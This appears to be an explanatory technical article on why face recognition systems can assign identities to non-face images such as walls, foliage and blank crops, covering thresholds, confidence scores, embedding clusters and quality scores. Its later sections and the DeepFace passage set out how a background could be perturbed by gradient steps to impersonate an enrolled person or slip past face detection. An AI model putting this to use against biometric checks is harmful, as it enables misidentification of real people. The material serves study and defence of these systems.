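# Adversarial perturbations that make face recognition systems identify people in backgrounds and other non-face images

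## How a face recognition system can name a person where there is no face

A face recognition system is software that compares a picture of a face, called the probe, with stored records of known people and reports whether any match. Some systems check a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. Others search everyone on file, as police forces and surveillance operators do. Each person's stored record is called a template, and the set of templates is called the gallery.

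Both sorts of system can report a match for a non-face image, meaning a picture in which a person sees no face, such as a stretch of wall, foliage or a blank frame. This sometimes happens by accident, but it can also be done deliberately. Anyone who can calculate how the software responds to small changes in the pixels can keep changing them until the picture matches a chosen person. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on photographs of faces, making one person pass as another. They have rarely measured them on backgrounds, so it is uncertain how far the results on faces carry over.

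### From a camera frame to a name

A face recognition system first runs a detector, a separate neural network, on an image such as a surveillance camera frame. The detector draws a box around each region that scores high enough as a face. RetinaFace, a common choice, also marks five landmarks in each box: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the boxed region by rotating, scaling and shifting it until the landmarks sit at fixed positions in a small square, usually 112 by 112 pixels. If the detector draws a box around a region that contains only brickwork, the software aligns it in the same way, moving the points marked as eyes to the standard eye positions.

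A second network, trained to tell people apart, turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. The system compares this embedding with stored embeddings, called templates, and computes one score per enrolled person. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical study of the technology, traces the reduction from some two million pixel values in the scene to 12,544 pixels after alignment, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score. In this basic design, no step after the detector checks whether the crop shows a face.

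The score is usually the cosine similarity of the two embeddings a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the input image's embedding and a gallery embedding. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to -1 (opposite directions). If the highest score in the gallery exceeds a match threshold, the system reports the name of the person with that score. Otherwise it reports "unknown".

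Engineers usually choose the threshold by running many comparisons between different people and deciding how many errors they can tolerate. The share of these comparisons that the system wrongly accepts is the false match rate (FMR), which many papers call the false accept rate. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026), the threshold for a target rate α and N comparisons between different people is the αN-th highest score. With a million comparisons and a target of 0.1%, that is the thousandth highest score. For ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) gives a threshold of 0.36 at a false accept rate of 0.1%. A cosine of 0.36 corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees, so two embeddings can point in rather different directions and still count as the same person.

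The 0.36 threshold applies to one network and one set of test images. A network that Dai and colleagues trained themselves reaches the same 0.1% error rate at a cosine of about 0.15. Its threshold for one false match in a million rose from 0.34 to 0.53 when they removed from the test set the people who also appeared in the training data. Builders of working systems often choose a threshold less carefully. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance framework built on ArcFace, uses an "experimentally adjusted" 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, uses 0.72, but its developers chose that value using 200 pairs of images, far too few to measure an error rate of 0.1%.

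Every comparison used to set the threshold is between two faces. An FMR of 0.1% means that 0.1% of comparisons between different people's faces score above the threshold of 0.36. It doesn't measure how often a picture of a hedge would. The rate for hedges could be lower or higher, and has to be measured separately.

In a search, a larger gallery makes a false match more likely. Suppose a system compares a face with a gallery of 1,000 people, and the face belongs to none of them. If each comparison independently had a 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be 1 - 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real comparisons are not independent, but the effect is in the same direction, which is why large galleries may need false match rates of one in a hundred million.

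### Three numbers called confidence

A report that a system matched a background "with high confidence" can refer to at least three quantities, and they measure different things.

The detector's score measures only how face-like a region is, not whose face it might be. A developer sets a cut-off for the score, and a low cut-off catches more blurred or half-hidden faces but also puts more boxes on background.

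A network that classifies pictures into a fixed list of people produces a softmax probability instead. It computes a raw score z for each person and converts the scores with

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... )

so that the probabilities over everyone on the list add up to 1. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for three people give the first of them a probability of 97.6%. Raw scores of -5, -9 and -10 give exactly the same 97.6%, because only the differences count. A picture of a wall that fits all three people badly, but one of them slightly less badly, can therefore come out as a near-certain identification unless the list includes an option for "none of these".

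The third quantity, cosine similarity compared with a threshold, is not a probability. With ArcFace at Deb's threshold, a score of 0.40 counts as a match, but it does not mean there is a 40% chance that the names agree. The system can also answer "unknown", since every template can score low at once.

Developers sometimes confuse similarity with confidence. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes an access-control system that labels cosine similarity "confidence" and accepts a face if it exceeds 0.4 and the straight-line distance between the embeddings is below 1.0. Because the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 - 2 × cosine. A distance below 1.0 therefore requires a cosine above 0.5, so the 0.4 threshold has no effect. Amazon's documentation for its Rekognition service defines a "similarity" for each match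 and a separate "confidence" that the searched box contains a face, but another Amazon reference page uses "confidence" for both.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking High Confidence* that commercial face recognition services typically return a match score without publishing the formula behind it. Amazon Rekognition's scores run from 0 to 100, and Amazon recommends a threshold of 99 or more for law enforcement. Without the formula, people outside the company can't assume that a score of 99 means a cosine similarity of 0.99 or odds of 99 to 1.

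### Where a background crop gets in

Non-face images probably enter a face recognition system most often through false detections. *Watchlist Challenge* (Kasım, Boult and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used photographs of students who did not know a camera was recording them. Entrants had to find the faces in 20,534 test images and compare each face with a watchlist of 1,000 enrolled people. The relevant inputs here are unaltered non-face images, meaning boxes that the detector drew but that overlapped every labelled face by less than 20%.

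The organisers' baseline system used a detector with its cut-offs lowered to 0.2 to avoid missing blurred or occluded faces. With the match threshold at its loosest, it produced 25.63 false identifications per image. The test set has only about 1.3 unenrolled faces per image, so roughly 24 of those false identifications must have been in boxes with no labelled face. A competing entry that combined the RetinaFace detector with the AdaFace recognition network produced 1.45 false identifications per image at its own loosest setting. Most of that gap comes from how many background boxes each detector accepted as faces.

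The match threshold also affects whether a false detection gets a name, and Kasım and colleagues measured how much. At its loosest setting, DaliFace, the entry that handled background best, rejected 36% of its false detections and gave the other 64% the name of an enrolled student. It rejected only about 2% of unenrolled faces at that setting, so DaliFace, at least, rejected ordinary background more readily than strangers. The setting is extreme, and stricter thresholds reject more.

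Results were more mixed in an earlier round of the competition. Günther, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge*, found that two of three entries rejected almost all their false detections even at low thresholds, while the third eventually assigned an enrolled person to every one of them. The organisers also noted that IJB-A, then the latest benchmark for the task, did not count naming a false detection as an error. The label "non-face" in these studies may not always be accurate. The annotators had missed 3,885 faces in the 2017 test set, which the organisers had to add, and a box that overlaps only slightly with a labelled face can still contain part of a head.

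An attacker can sometimes bypass the face detector instead of attacking it, because many services accept pictures that the user has already cropped. A service may still check these crops, as Rekognition does by looking for a face before it searches. In other software the check is optional. DeepFace, an open-source library that wraps several recognition networks, includes a test file, *test enforce detection*, that gives it an entirely black image. By default the library raises an error, but with the "enforce_detection" setting off, it returns an embedding as though the black square were a face. The test doesn't show that this embedding matches anyone. The library's documentation suggests switching the setting off for low-resolution images, so a developer who only wants to stop the program from failing on small faces also removes the safeguard against images with no face.

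The background can also cause errors when the enrolled image contains no face, even if the probe is a good image of one. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) explains that an ISO standard for face photographs recommends a plain backdrop partly because lines and curves can confuse a detector. The review considers that reason outdated because modern detectors are better and a system can keep only the largest region detected as a face. That seems right for passport photographs, but it is less reassuring for templates that software collected from the web or a street camera, where the largest detected region may not be a face.

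While checking which people in a benchmark also appeared in a large training set, Dai and colleagues found that images with no discernible face can match many different people. They searched about two million stored training images, one per identity, for the closest match to each benchmark person, and flagged 510 people whose best match exceeded a cosine similarity of 0.52. In 34.5% of these matches the stored picture showed no discernible face, although such pictures made up only 3.3% of the stored images. Many were blank crops, fields of uniform colour or severely blurred. Thirty useless images were the best match for 184 of the 510 people. The images were unaltered and came from a research dataset, not a live system, but a gallery search performs the same operation. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) reports a related pattern, in which unrecognisable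 faces and non-faces cluster in one region of embedding space.

Some systems enrol new pictures automatically. In *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026), a probe that matches a person above 0.5 can become a new template for that person if its similarity to the existing ones is below 0.985. The upper limit is meant to keep out near-duplicates and let in new viewpoints. A background crop that the detector mistook for a face and that scored 0.55 would meet both conditions, and similar crops could then match the new template.

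### Perturbations and the four kinds of input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that someone computes in order to alter a network's output in a chosen way. Deb and colleagues write it as x + δ, where x is the original image and δ the change, with a limit on the size of δ so that people see little difference. Impersonation means making the result match a chosen person who is not in the picture. If f is the embedding network, t the target's template and τ the match threshold, the attacker wants

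cosine similarity of f(x + δ) and t ≥ τ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change allowed. The opposite goal, which Deb and colleagues study, is to stop a face from matching its owner. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, call this dodging, and distinguish attacks that edit the pixels after the camera has captured them from attacks with stickers, glasses or light in front of the lens.

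The size limit matters more for a wall than for a face because a large change to a wall can amount to painting a face on it, and a match with a painted face would not be surprising. A large change to a photograph of a person makes the photograph look odd at worst.

The starting image thus determines what a successful attack can show. There are four kinds:

- An untouched non-face image comes straight from a camera or a file. Results on it show how often the failure happens by accident.
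- A perturbed non-face image is a real background plus a computed change, small enough that people still see only background.
- An image synthesised from noise starts as random pixels, and an optimiser adjusts it until the network responds strongly. If people find the result meaningless and the network labels it with high confidence, it is a fooling image.
- An altered face starts as a photograph of a real person. Most published attacks belong here.

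An altered face already has eyes and a mouth in the right places, and the detector would have accepted it before it was altered. A successful attack on such an image proves that an attacker can move an embedding from one person towards another, but not that the same effort would move the embedding of a patch of foliage as far.

### Four cases from 1991

Face recognition systems could name people in non-face images by accident even before deep learning. *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (Turk and Pentland, 1991) described a system that treats an image as a list of pixel values, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. Pictures of faces resemble one another and occupy only a small part of that space. Turk and Pentland subtracted the average face Ψ from each training picture, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data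 vary most, to obtain a few characteristic patterns u_1, u_2 and so on. These patterns are called "eigenfaces" because they look like ghostly faces, and the flat subspace they span is called "face space". Seven eigenfaces were enough in many of their tests.

To recognise a new image Γ, the system subtracts the average, Φ = Γ - Ψ, and computes a weight for each eigenface, ω_i = u_i · Φ. The list of weights plays the part that an embedding plays today. The system compares it with the stored weights of each known person and takes the nearest. But a handful of weights cannot pin down thousands of pixels. Any number of images share the same weights, and most of them look nothing like a face. Turk and Pentland therefore computed a second quantity, the distance ε between the image and its own reconstruction from eigenfaces:

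ε² = ‖Φ - Φ_f‖², where Φ_f = ω_1 u_1 + ω_2 u_2 + ...

Since the eigenfaces are perpendicular and of length 1, this equals ‖Φ‖² minus the sum of the squared weights. It measures how much of the picture the eigenfaces cannot reproduce.

As a toy example, suppose that images have three pixels, the eigenfaces are the first two coordinates, the enrolled person has weights (3, 4), and both distances have a limit of 5.

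| Case | Pixels after subtracting the average | Distance to the person | Distance from face space | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | 0 | 1 | the enrolled person |
| 2 | (-9, 9, 1) | 13 | 1 | an unknown face |
| 3 | (3, 4, 40) | 0 | 40 | not a face |
| 4 | (-9, 9, 40) | 13 | 40 | not a face |

The picture (3, 4, 40) has the same weights as the enrolled person, so a system that compares only weights accepts it as a perfect match. The system could reject it by also checking its distance from face space, which is √(9 + 16 + 1600 - 25) = 40. Turk and Pentland wrote that such an image, far from face space and near a known person, "typically shows up as a false positive in most recognition systems". The gap is larger in their own example than in this toy one: two faces from the training set lie at distances of 29.8 and 58.5 from face space, and an unmodified non-face image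 lies at 5217.4.

They wanted the second test because tightening the limit on the distance to a person removes errors but also rejects real faces. When they tightened it until every accepted identification was correct, the system rejected 19% of known faces under changed lighting, 39% under changed head orientation and 60% under changed head size. Checking the distance from face space as well could let the system keep a looser limit and still catch false matches. The same distance also served to detect faces, since one can compute it at every position in a picture and look for low values. As in the self-enrolling gallery of 2026, recognised pictures could join the training set, but here they had to pass both tests first.

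Cosine similarity between embeddings corresponds to the distance to a person. The usual modern pipeline doesn't compute an equivalent of the distance from face space, and relies on the detector to have already determined whether the image shows a face.

### Learning the background

Turk and Pentland already knew that background, which made up a significant part of the images in their experiments, could interfere with recognition. They proposed fading out the edges of each picture so that the middle of the face counted most. This helps when a face is present but does little when the system examines part of a scene that contains only shelves or leaves.

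Singh and Rajagopalan (2002), in *Background learning for robust face recognition*, found that the eigenface method works quite well on cropped faces but raises many false alarms when the faces appear in arbitrary scenes. Rajagopalan, Chellappa and Koterba (2005), in *Background learning for robust face recognition with PCA*, reported that the method may miss faces completely or wrongly associate many background patterns with people in the training set. These errors occurred on ordinary backgrounds that no attacker had altered.

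To reduce false alarms, Rajagopalan and colleagues modeled the background as well as the faces. For each test image, they applied principal component analysis to patterns from the image's own background, just as for faces, to build an "eigenbackground" space. They then derived a classifier that uses both spaces to separate faces from non-faces. A single face space can only measure how badly a window of the image fits faces, so someone has to choose a cutoff for rejecting it. With a second space, a window full of leaves can fit the background model better than it fits any face. They report good recognition with fewer false alarms on real cluttered scenes. The method needs a new background model for every image, and they designed it for scenery that nobody had tampered with.

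## Why a network trained on faces gives other images an identity

Nothing in the usual design or training of a face recognition network prevents the embedding of a hedge photo from matching a person's. A simple calculation suggests that an unaltered photo of a hedge should almost never match anyone, but the actual rate depends on where in the embedding space trained networks place images unlike their training images.

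### Training that only separates people

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, describe a widely used way of training such a network. One of their training sets, MS1MV2, holds 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. A final layer of the network stores one direction per person, which acts as the centre of that person's images. Let θ_j be the angle between an image's embedding and the centre of person j. For an image of person y, training minimises

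loss = -log( exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / [exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s·cos θ_j)] )

The scale s is 64. The margin m is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. It makes the task harder by treating each image as if it lay that much further from its own person's centre than it does. The angle between an image and that centre falls from about 90 degrees to about 30 during training.

The sum in the denominator includes only the people in the training set. The loss falls when the network places an image closer to its own person and further from the others. It has no term for images that show no one, so a crop of brickwork could be included only if it were labelled as one of those people.

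Face recognition networks do seem to train on some images without faces, since some of the training pictures that Dai and colleagues searched showed no discernible face. If a network trains on a blank crop labelled with a person's name, the loss falls as the crop's embedding moves towards that person's centre.

After training, Deng and colleagues discard the final layer and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings. This lets the system enrol people who were not in the training set, but it also means the network never outputs "unknown". The system can reject an image only if its similarities to the enrolled faces fall below the match threshold, and training did nothing to make those similarities low for backgrounds.

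*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reliable Face Recognition* (2020) attributes unreasonable decisions on non-faces to this gap in training. In its example, a network confidently matches an unaltered, texture-rich non-face patch to the face of an old man. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* adds that developers train face detectors and recognition networks on different kinds of pictures. Detectors learn from faces of every quality, including hopelessly blurred ones, while recognition networks learn mostly from faces clear enough for someone to label. Even a detector that makes no mistakes therefore sends the recognition network many crops of a kind it never trained on.

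### Many images share one embedding

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. The embedding contains 512, but only 511 can vary independently because the system scales the embedding to length 1. Finding an image with a particular embedding therefore means solving 511 equations in 37,632 unknowns. Where the embedding changes smoothly with the pixels and the equations are independent, the solutions form a set with 37,632 - 511 = 37,121 dimensions.

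Suppose, for example, that a toy network takes an image with three pixels, copies the first two, and scales the result to length 1. The images (3, 4, 1), (3, 4, 40) and (0.3, 0.4, 40) all have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), because changing the third pixel or multiplying the first two by the same positive number doesn't affect the output. The image has three degrees of freedom and the embedding has one, so each embedding is shared by a two-dimensional set of images that the system can't tell apart.

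An image matches when the cosine similarity between its embedding and the template exceeds the threshold, so the two need not be identical. The matching images therefore fill a region that has all 37,632 dimensions of image space.

However, every system that recognises people has to map many images to one answer, since two photographs of the same woman in different light should give nearly the same embedding. In principle, every image in the 37,121-dimensional set could be a picture of her. The count of dimensions doesn't show that any of the images look like a wall, or that one lies close to a given photograph of a wall. That depends on which features the network ignores.

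If the embeddings of a wall and a face point in the same direction, a system cannot tell from the direction alone which image is the face. Turk and Pentland's distance from face space could separate the two, but computing it requires a reconstruction of the image, which a modern embedding does not provide.

### What the length of the embedding can reveal

The toy network also lost the strength of its response when it scaled its output. The images (3, 4, 40) and (0.3, 0.4, 40) gave raw outputs of length 5 and 0.5, which became identical after scaling. Deng and colleagues scale ArcFace's embeddings in the same way so that the prediction depends only on angles. Cosine similarity would ignore the length even without this scaling.

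In real networks, the length before scaling is often related to the quality of the face image. *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* (2024) credits Ranjan and colleagues with first proposing this link. According to *AdaFace* (2022), the length correlates with image quality in networks trained with margin losses like ArcFace's, and the correlation is similar whatever the form of the margin. AdaFace uses the length as a proxy for quality to decide which training images to weight more heavily.

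*MagFace* (2021) goes further by training the network to give more recognisable faces longer embeddings. Discarding the faces with the shortest embeddings reduced verification errors more than discarding faces by the other quality measures the researchers compared, even when a separate ArcFace network did the matching. Measures based only on general image quality did worse, probably because a sharp photograph can still show a face turned away or half covered.

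A background that activates few of the network's face features might therefore produce a short embedding, which scaling would make as long as any other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reliable Face Recognition* filters out non-faces and poor-quality face images using embedding length and a prediction of the network's own uncertainty. Because it combines the two signals, its success doesn't show how well length works alone.

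Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* that length does not always reflect how recognisable a face is, particularly in tiny images. On TinyFace, a set of very low-resolution photographs, MagFace gave some of its lowest scores to several good faces, which a cut-off on length would have rejected. So the length that normalisation discards is a useful clue to whether an image shows a face, but not a dependable test.

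### Confidence far from the training images

Some networks can become more confident as a picture becomes less like any of their training images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU classifiers, which alternate linear steps with a step that sets negative values to zero.

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within one region, the raw score of each class k is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

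f_k(z) = v_k · z + a_k

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions and none of them curves back on itself, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region the lead of the top class k over any other class j is

α(v_k - v_j) · x + (a_k - a_j)

Class k's lead over the other classes grows without limit as α grows, and its softmax probability approaches 100%. With two classes and constants of zero, a lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Multiplying the input by five raises the lead to 10 and the probability to 99.995%, although the input has only become more extreme.

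The theorem requires that the raw scores be piecewise linear in this way and that no two classes have the same v within a region. Hein and colleagues consider the second condition almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. Under these conditions, the result holds for almost every starting input x. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

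They therefore tested valid images, using classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs of objects in ten categories (CIFAR-10). They multiplied the pixel values of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the values to the valid range. In each test, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so the images are nearly white with scattered specks.

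Ordinary noise had a milder effect, with average confidence ranging from 46% for the digit classifier to 83% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. When an optimiser changed each value of the noise by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence reached 100% for every classifier. The resulting images showed no digits or objects that a person could see.

Some networks have low confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

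Their theorem covers a face system that chooses from a fixed list of people using raw scores from a ReLU network. It does not cover ArcFace used with a match threshold, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Suppose an image x is multiplied by a growing factor α. If the layers before normalisation are piecewise linear, the embedding of αx has the form αVx + a once α is large enough, where V is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector. After the embedding is scaled to length 1, it approaches the direction Vx/‖Vx‖, as long as Vx is not zero. Its cosine with each template therefore approaches a fixed value too, and there is no particular reason to expect that value to be high. Scaling up an image would thus push the closed-list classifier towards certainty, but it would not push the cosine system towards a match.

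### How often random embeddings would match

As a baseline, if the network sent background crops in random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the cosine between a crop's embedding and a person's template would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The ArcFace threshold of 0.36 that Deb and colleagues give is about eight standard deviations above that average. The chance that a random embedding exceeds it for one template is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Even in a gallery of a million people, only about one random embedding in 50 billion would match anyone.

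If the system reports a softmax probability instead, it can assign a high probability to a match that the threshold would reject. For example, a system with 10,000 people and the scale of 64 used in ArcFace training might find that a crop has a cosine of 0.25 with one person and random cosines with the other 9,999. The average of exp(64c) over random cosines c is about e⁴, or 55, so the others add roughly 546,000 to the softmax sum. The one person adds e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, and therefore gets a probability of 8.9 / (8.9 + 0.55), or about 94%.

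| Cosine with one person | Softmax probability among 10,000 people | Chance that a random embedding reaches this cosine with that person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 1 in 210 million |
| 0.30 | 99.8% | 1 in 500 billion |
| 0.36 | 99.995% | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶ |

The percentages are approximate because a few unusually high cosines make up much of the sum. The last column shows that a random embedding is very unlikely to reach even 0.25. The example shows that someone altering a picture needs to change it less to get a high softmax probability than to pass a cosine threshold, so a "94% confident" result from a closed-list classifier may not carry over to a system that uses such a threshold. It doesn't predict that untouched walls will score 94%.

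A loose threshold also removes the protection. In a gallery of 1,000 people, the highest of 1,000 random cosines is typically about 0.14, so a system with a threshold below that would name most random embeddings. This may partly explain why DaliFace named so many of its false detections at its loosest setting.

Real embeddings do not point in random directions, though, as those of faces show. If they did, a false match rate of 0.1% would need a threshold of only about 0.14, but Deb and colleagues' figure is 0.36. The network that Dai and colleagues trained needs a threshold of about 0.15 at that error rate, which is close to the random figure. But for one false match in a million it needs at least 0.34, while random directions would need 0.21. In that network, the embeddings of most pairs of strangers are almost unrelated, but those of a few pairs are far more similar than chance would produce.

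Deng and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In a network trained on about 10,000 people, each person's centre was on average 71.6 degrees from the nearest other centre, compared with about 80 degrees for 10,000 random directions. For people in a separate test set, the average was 66.6 degrees.

People resemble one another, so some closeness between the embeddings of their faces is expected. A background such as a hedge does not resemble anyone in the gallery, unless its texture happens to activate the same features as wrinkled skin. It matters more whether the network gives backgrounds similar embeddings to each other, because a gallery can also contain bad pictures that a background might match.

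### The unrecognizable cluster

*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* reports that pictures of different people have similar embeddings once the faces are too degraded to recognise. Researchers at Amazon degraded pictures of eight celebrities step by step with blur, covering and other damage. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the pictures moved from a separate group for each celebrity into one common group, away from the average position of the recognisable faces.

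In a larger test, researchers took 10,000 faces from DeepGlint, a training set, and corrupted 1,000 of them by blurring, rotating, distorting or covering them, or by lowering their resolution. They then grouped the embeddings with a clustering algorithm, which starts with each image in its own group and merges groups that are close together. One group was more than a hundred times larger than any other, and it contained the unreadable pictures.

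The second experiment used naturally damaged images. The researchers ran a detector on WIDER FACE, a collection of crowd and street scenes for testing detectors, and clustered the crops it returned. Again, one very large group appeared. It contained unreadable crops that did not look alike, including dark pictures, blurred pictures and covered faces. The researchers note that dark pictures and blurred pictures usually form separate groups in a general object recognition network.

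The clustering method calls for some caution because at least one WIDER FACE run used single linkage, which merges two groups as soon as any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. A long chain of neighbours can then become one group even if its ends are far apart. But other measurements suggest a compact cluster. The average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) was 0.39 for the DeepGlint cluster and 0.32 for the WIDER FACE one. The centres found from different image sources were only about 0.05 apart, and several networks with different losses and training sets put mostly the same images in the cluster.

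These distances are small enough to cause false matches. An average distance of 0.39 corresponds to a cosine of 0.61. If that is the typical cosine between two members of the cluster, they match easily at a threshold of 0.36. If it is the typical cosine between a member and the cluster's centre, two crops that share only that central direction have a cosine of about 0.61² = 0.37, just above the threshold. The comparison is rough because the threshold comes from a different network.

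Unrecognizable images are much less likely to match a recognizable face than to match each other. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* reports that they lie about as far from recognizable faces as different people's faces lie from each other. If an image of a wall lands in the unrecognizable cluster, a system comparing it with a gallery of clear photographs should reject it about as often as it rejects a stranger's face. But if the gallery contains even one unrecognizable template, the system could match many walls and blurred faces to it.

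Dai and colleagues found that a few useless pictures were the best match for many people in a benchmark. The cluster explains these matches if the benchmark pictures of those people were also hard to read. If those pictures showed clear faces, the matches must have another cause, such as blank crops labeled with a real person's name in the training data.

### The recognizability score

The Amazon researchers turned the cluster into a score. They average the embeddings of known unreadable images, scale the result to length 1 to get a centre c, and compute for each new embedding f

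recognizability score = 1 - c · f

An image at the centre of the cluster scores 0, and one at right angles to it scores 1. The system compares two images as usual only if both score at least 0.60, meaning each has a cosine of at most 0.40 with the centre. Otherwise it returns "unsure", which the researchers counted as a non-match in the main test.

The cut-off of 0.60 was chosen using pairs of very small faces from TinyFace. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it reduced the share of true pairs that the system missed from 98% to 58%. Cut-offs of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 gave between 58% and 59%, so the exact value matters little on this dataset.

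The main results come from IJB-C, a benchmark of celebrity photographs and video frames. The inputs were untouched images and the test compared them one pair at a time:

| False match rate | True pairs missed without the score | True pairs missed with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.8% | 38.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4% | 18.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.7% |

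Rejecting more pairs leads to fewer missed matches, presumably because of the threshold. Without the score, unreadable crops of different people produce so many high similarities that the threshold has to be very strict to keep false matches at one in 100,000. With those crops removed, the threshold can be lower, and more true pairs pass. The benefit almost disappears at a false match rate of one in 1,000, where the threshold was already low enough.

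SER-FIQ, which rates image quality by how stable an embedding is under random changes to the network, did nearly as well, with 20.2% missed at one in 100,000. Much of the gain therefore comes from rejecting unreadable crops, whichever sound method is used.

The researchers also used the score to combine several pictures of one person into a template, weighting each embedding by the square of its score. They report 24% fewer errors at a rate of one false match in 100,000. In their figures for one network, the miss rate fell from 12.6% to 9.3%, a 26% reduction. A stronger network improved less, from 5.9% to 5.3%.

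Another experiment, which like the others involved no attacker, supports the idea that the embeddings of unreadable pictures share one direction. The researchers subtracted from every embedding its component along the centre c, then averaged the embeddings as usual, without giving less weight to poor images. Missed pairs fell from 11.4% to 6.4%, almost the same as the 6.3% they got with weighting. Removing this one direction out of 512 undid most of the harm that bad frames did to a template.

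Chai and colleagues tested the cluster again in 2023, using crops from two sets of pedestrian video. They ran a face detector on the video, where most of the detected faces were unreadable, and used the average of the crops as the cluster's centre. The distances of TinyFace images from that centre formed two peaks, one of them close to the cluster. People also found the faces in the nearer peak hard to recognise.

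However, they disagree with treating every image near the cluster as unusable. They trained networks to push hard faces away from the centre while also training them to tell people apart. On TinyFace, the share of probes whose closest match in the gallery was the right person rose from 70.3% to 71.9% for a small network. This modest gain shows that at least some images near the cluster still contain usable information about identity. A low recognizability score is therefore weak evidence that a crop contains no face.

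### Do real non-faces join the cluster?

*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* mentions non-faces among the pictures with low recognizability but doesn't measure them separately. The corrupted DeepGlint images all began as faces. The WIDER FACE crops came from a detector and may include some false detections, but the researchers don't count them. The error reductions on IJB-C were measured on pictures of people. The study therefore doesn't show what share of walls or foliage would score below 0.60.

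Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined unaltered non-face images more directly. They trained a network on MS-1M, a large set of celebrity photographs from the web, and gave it pictures from ImageNet, a general collection of objects and scenes. The ImageNet pictures clustered near a single point in the network's feature space. Non-faces and face-like patterns were closest to that point, poor-quality face images were farther away, and good-quality ones were farthest.

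They explain the pattern by how training moves the features. Before training, a network with random weights sends nearly all images to almost the same point. Each training step then changes the weights θ, and the features F(x) of an image x move at a rate

dF(x)/dt = -Σ_m K(x, x_m) · g_m

where x_m is a training image, g_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to that image's features, and K(x, x_m) measures how similarly the features of x and x_m depend on the weights. A photograph of a face has a large K with many training faces, so training carries it far from the starting point. A picture of a hedge has a small K with all of them and stays near where it began. On this account, non-faces lie together because training left them behind, and not because they have anything in common.

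Huang and colleagues used the distance to detect unfamiliar images, taking the average features of random noise as the central point. They tested whether it could distinguish MS-1M photographs from IJB-C video frames. Their method scored 86.7 on a standard measure of separation, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The highest softmax probability scored 60.0, so it is a poor guide to whether an image resembles the training set. But the unfamiliar images in this test were low-quality pictures of faces, so the result doesn't give an error rate for non-faces. The method also combined distances from several layers, using weights fitted on 1,000 images from each set.

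The two accounts of the cluster do not agree completely. If unfamiliar images stay near their starting point, the centre of the cluster should hardly move during training. In ten training runs, *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* found that the cluster formed early but that its centre then shifted considerably, with the unreadable images staying together. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, since Huang and colleagues measured straight-line distances between features and the Amazon team measured angles after normalisation. A small movement near the origin can greatly change an embedding's angle. Unreadable faces, which still resemble faces a little, may also move together during training in a way that an image of a hedge does not.

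## How a non-face image is altered until it matches a person

An unaltered photograph of a hedge will rarely match anyone in a gallery of clear faces, but an attacker who has the network's weights doesn't have to rely on a chance match. The weights determine how each pixel affects the embedding, so software can calculate which small changes would move the embedding towards a chosen person's template. The starting picture doesn't need to contain a face, although nearly all the experiments on face recognition networks began with one.

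### The gradient step

As before, x is the starting image, δ the change, f the network and t the target's template. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

S(δ) = cosine similarity of f(x + δ) and t

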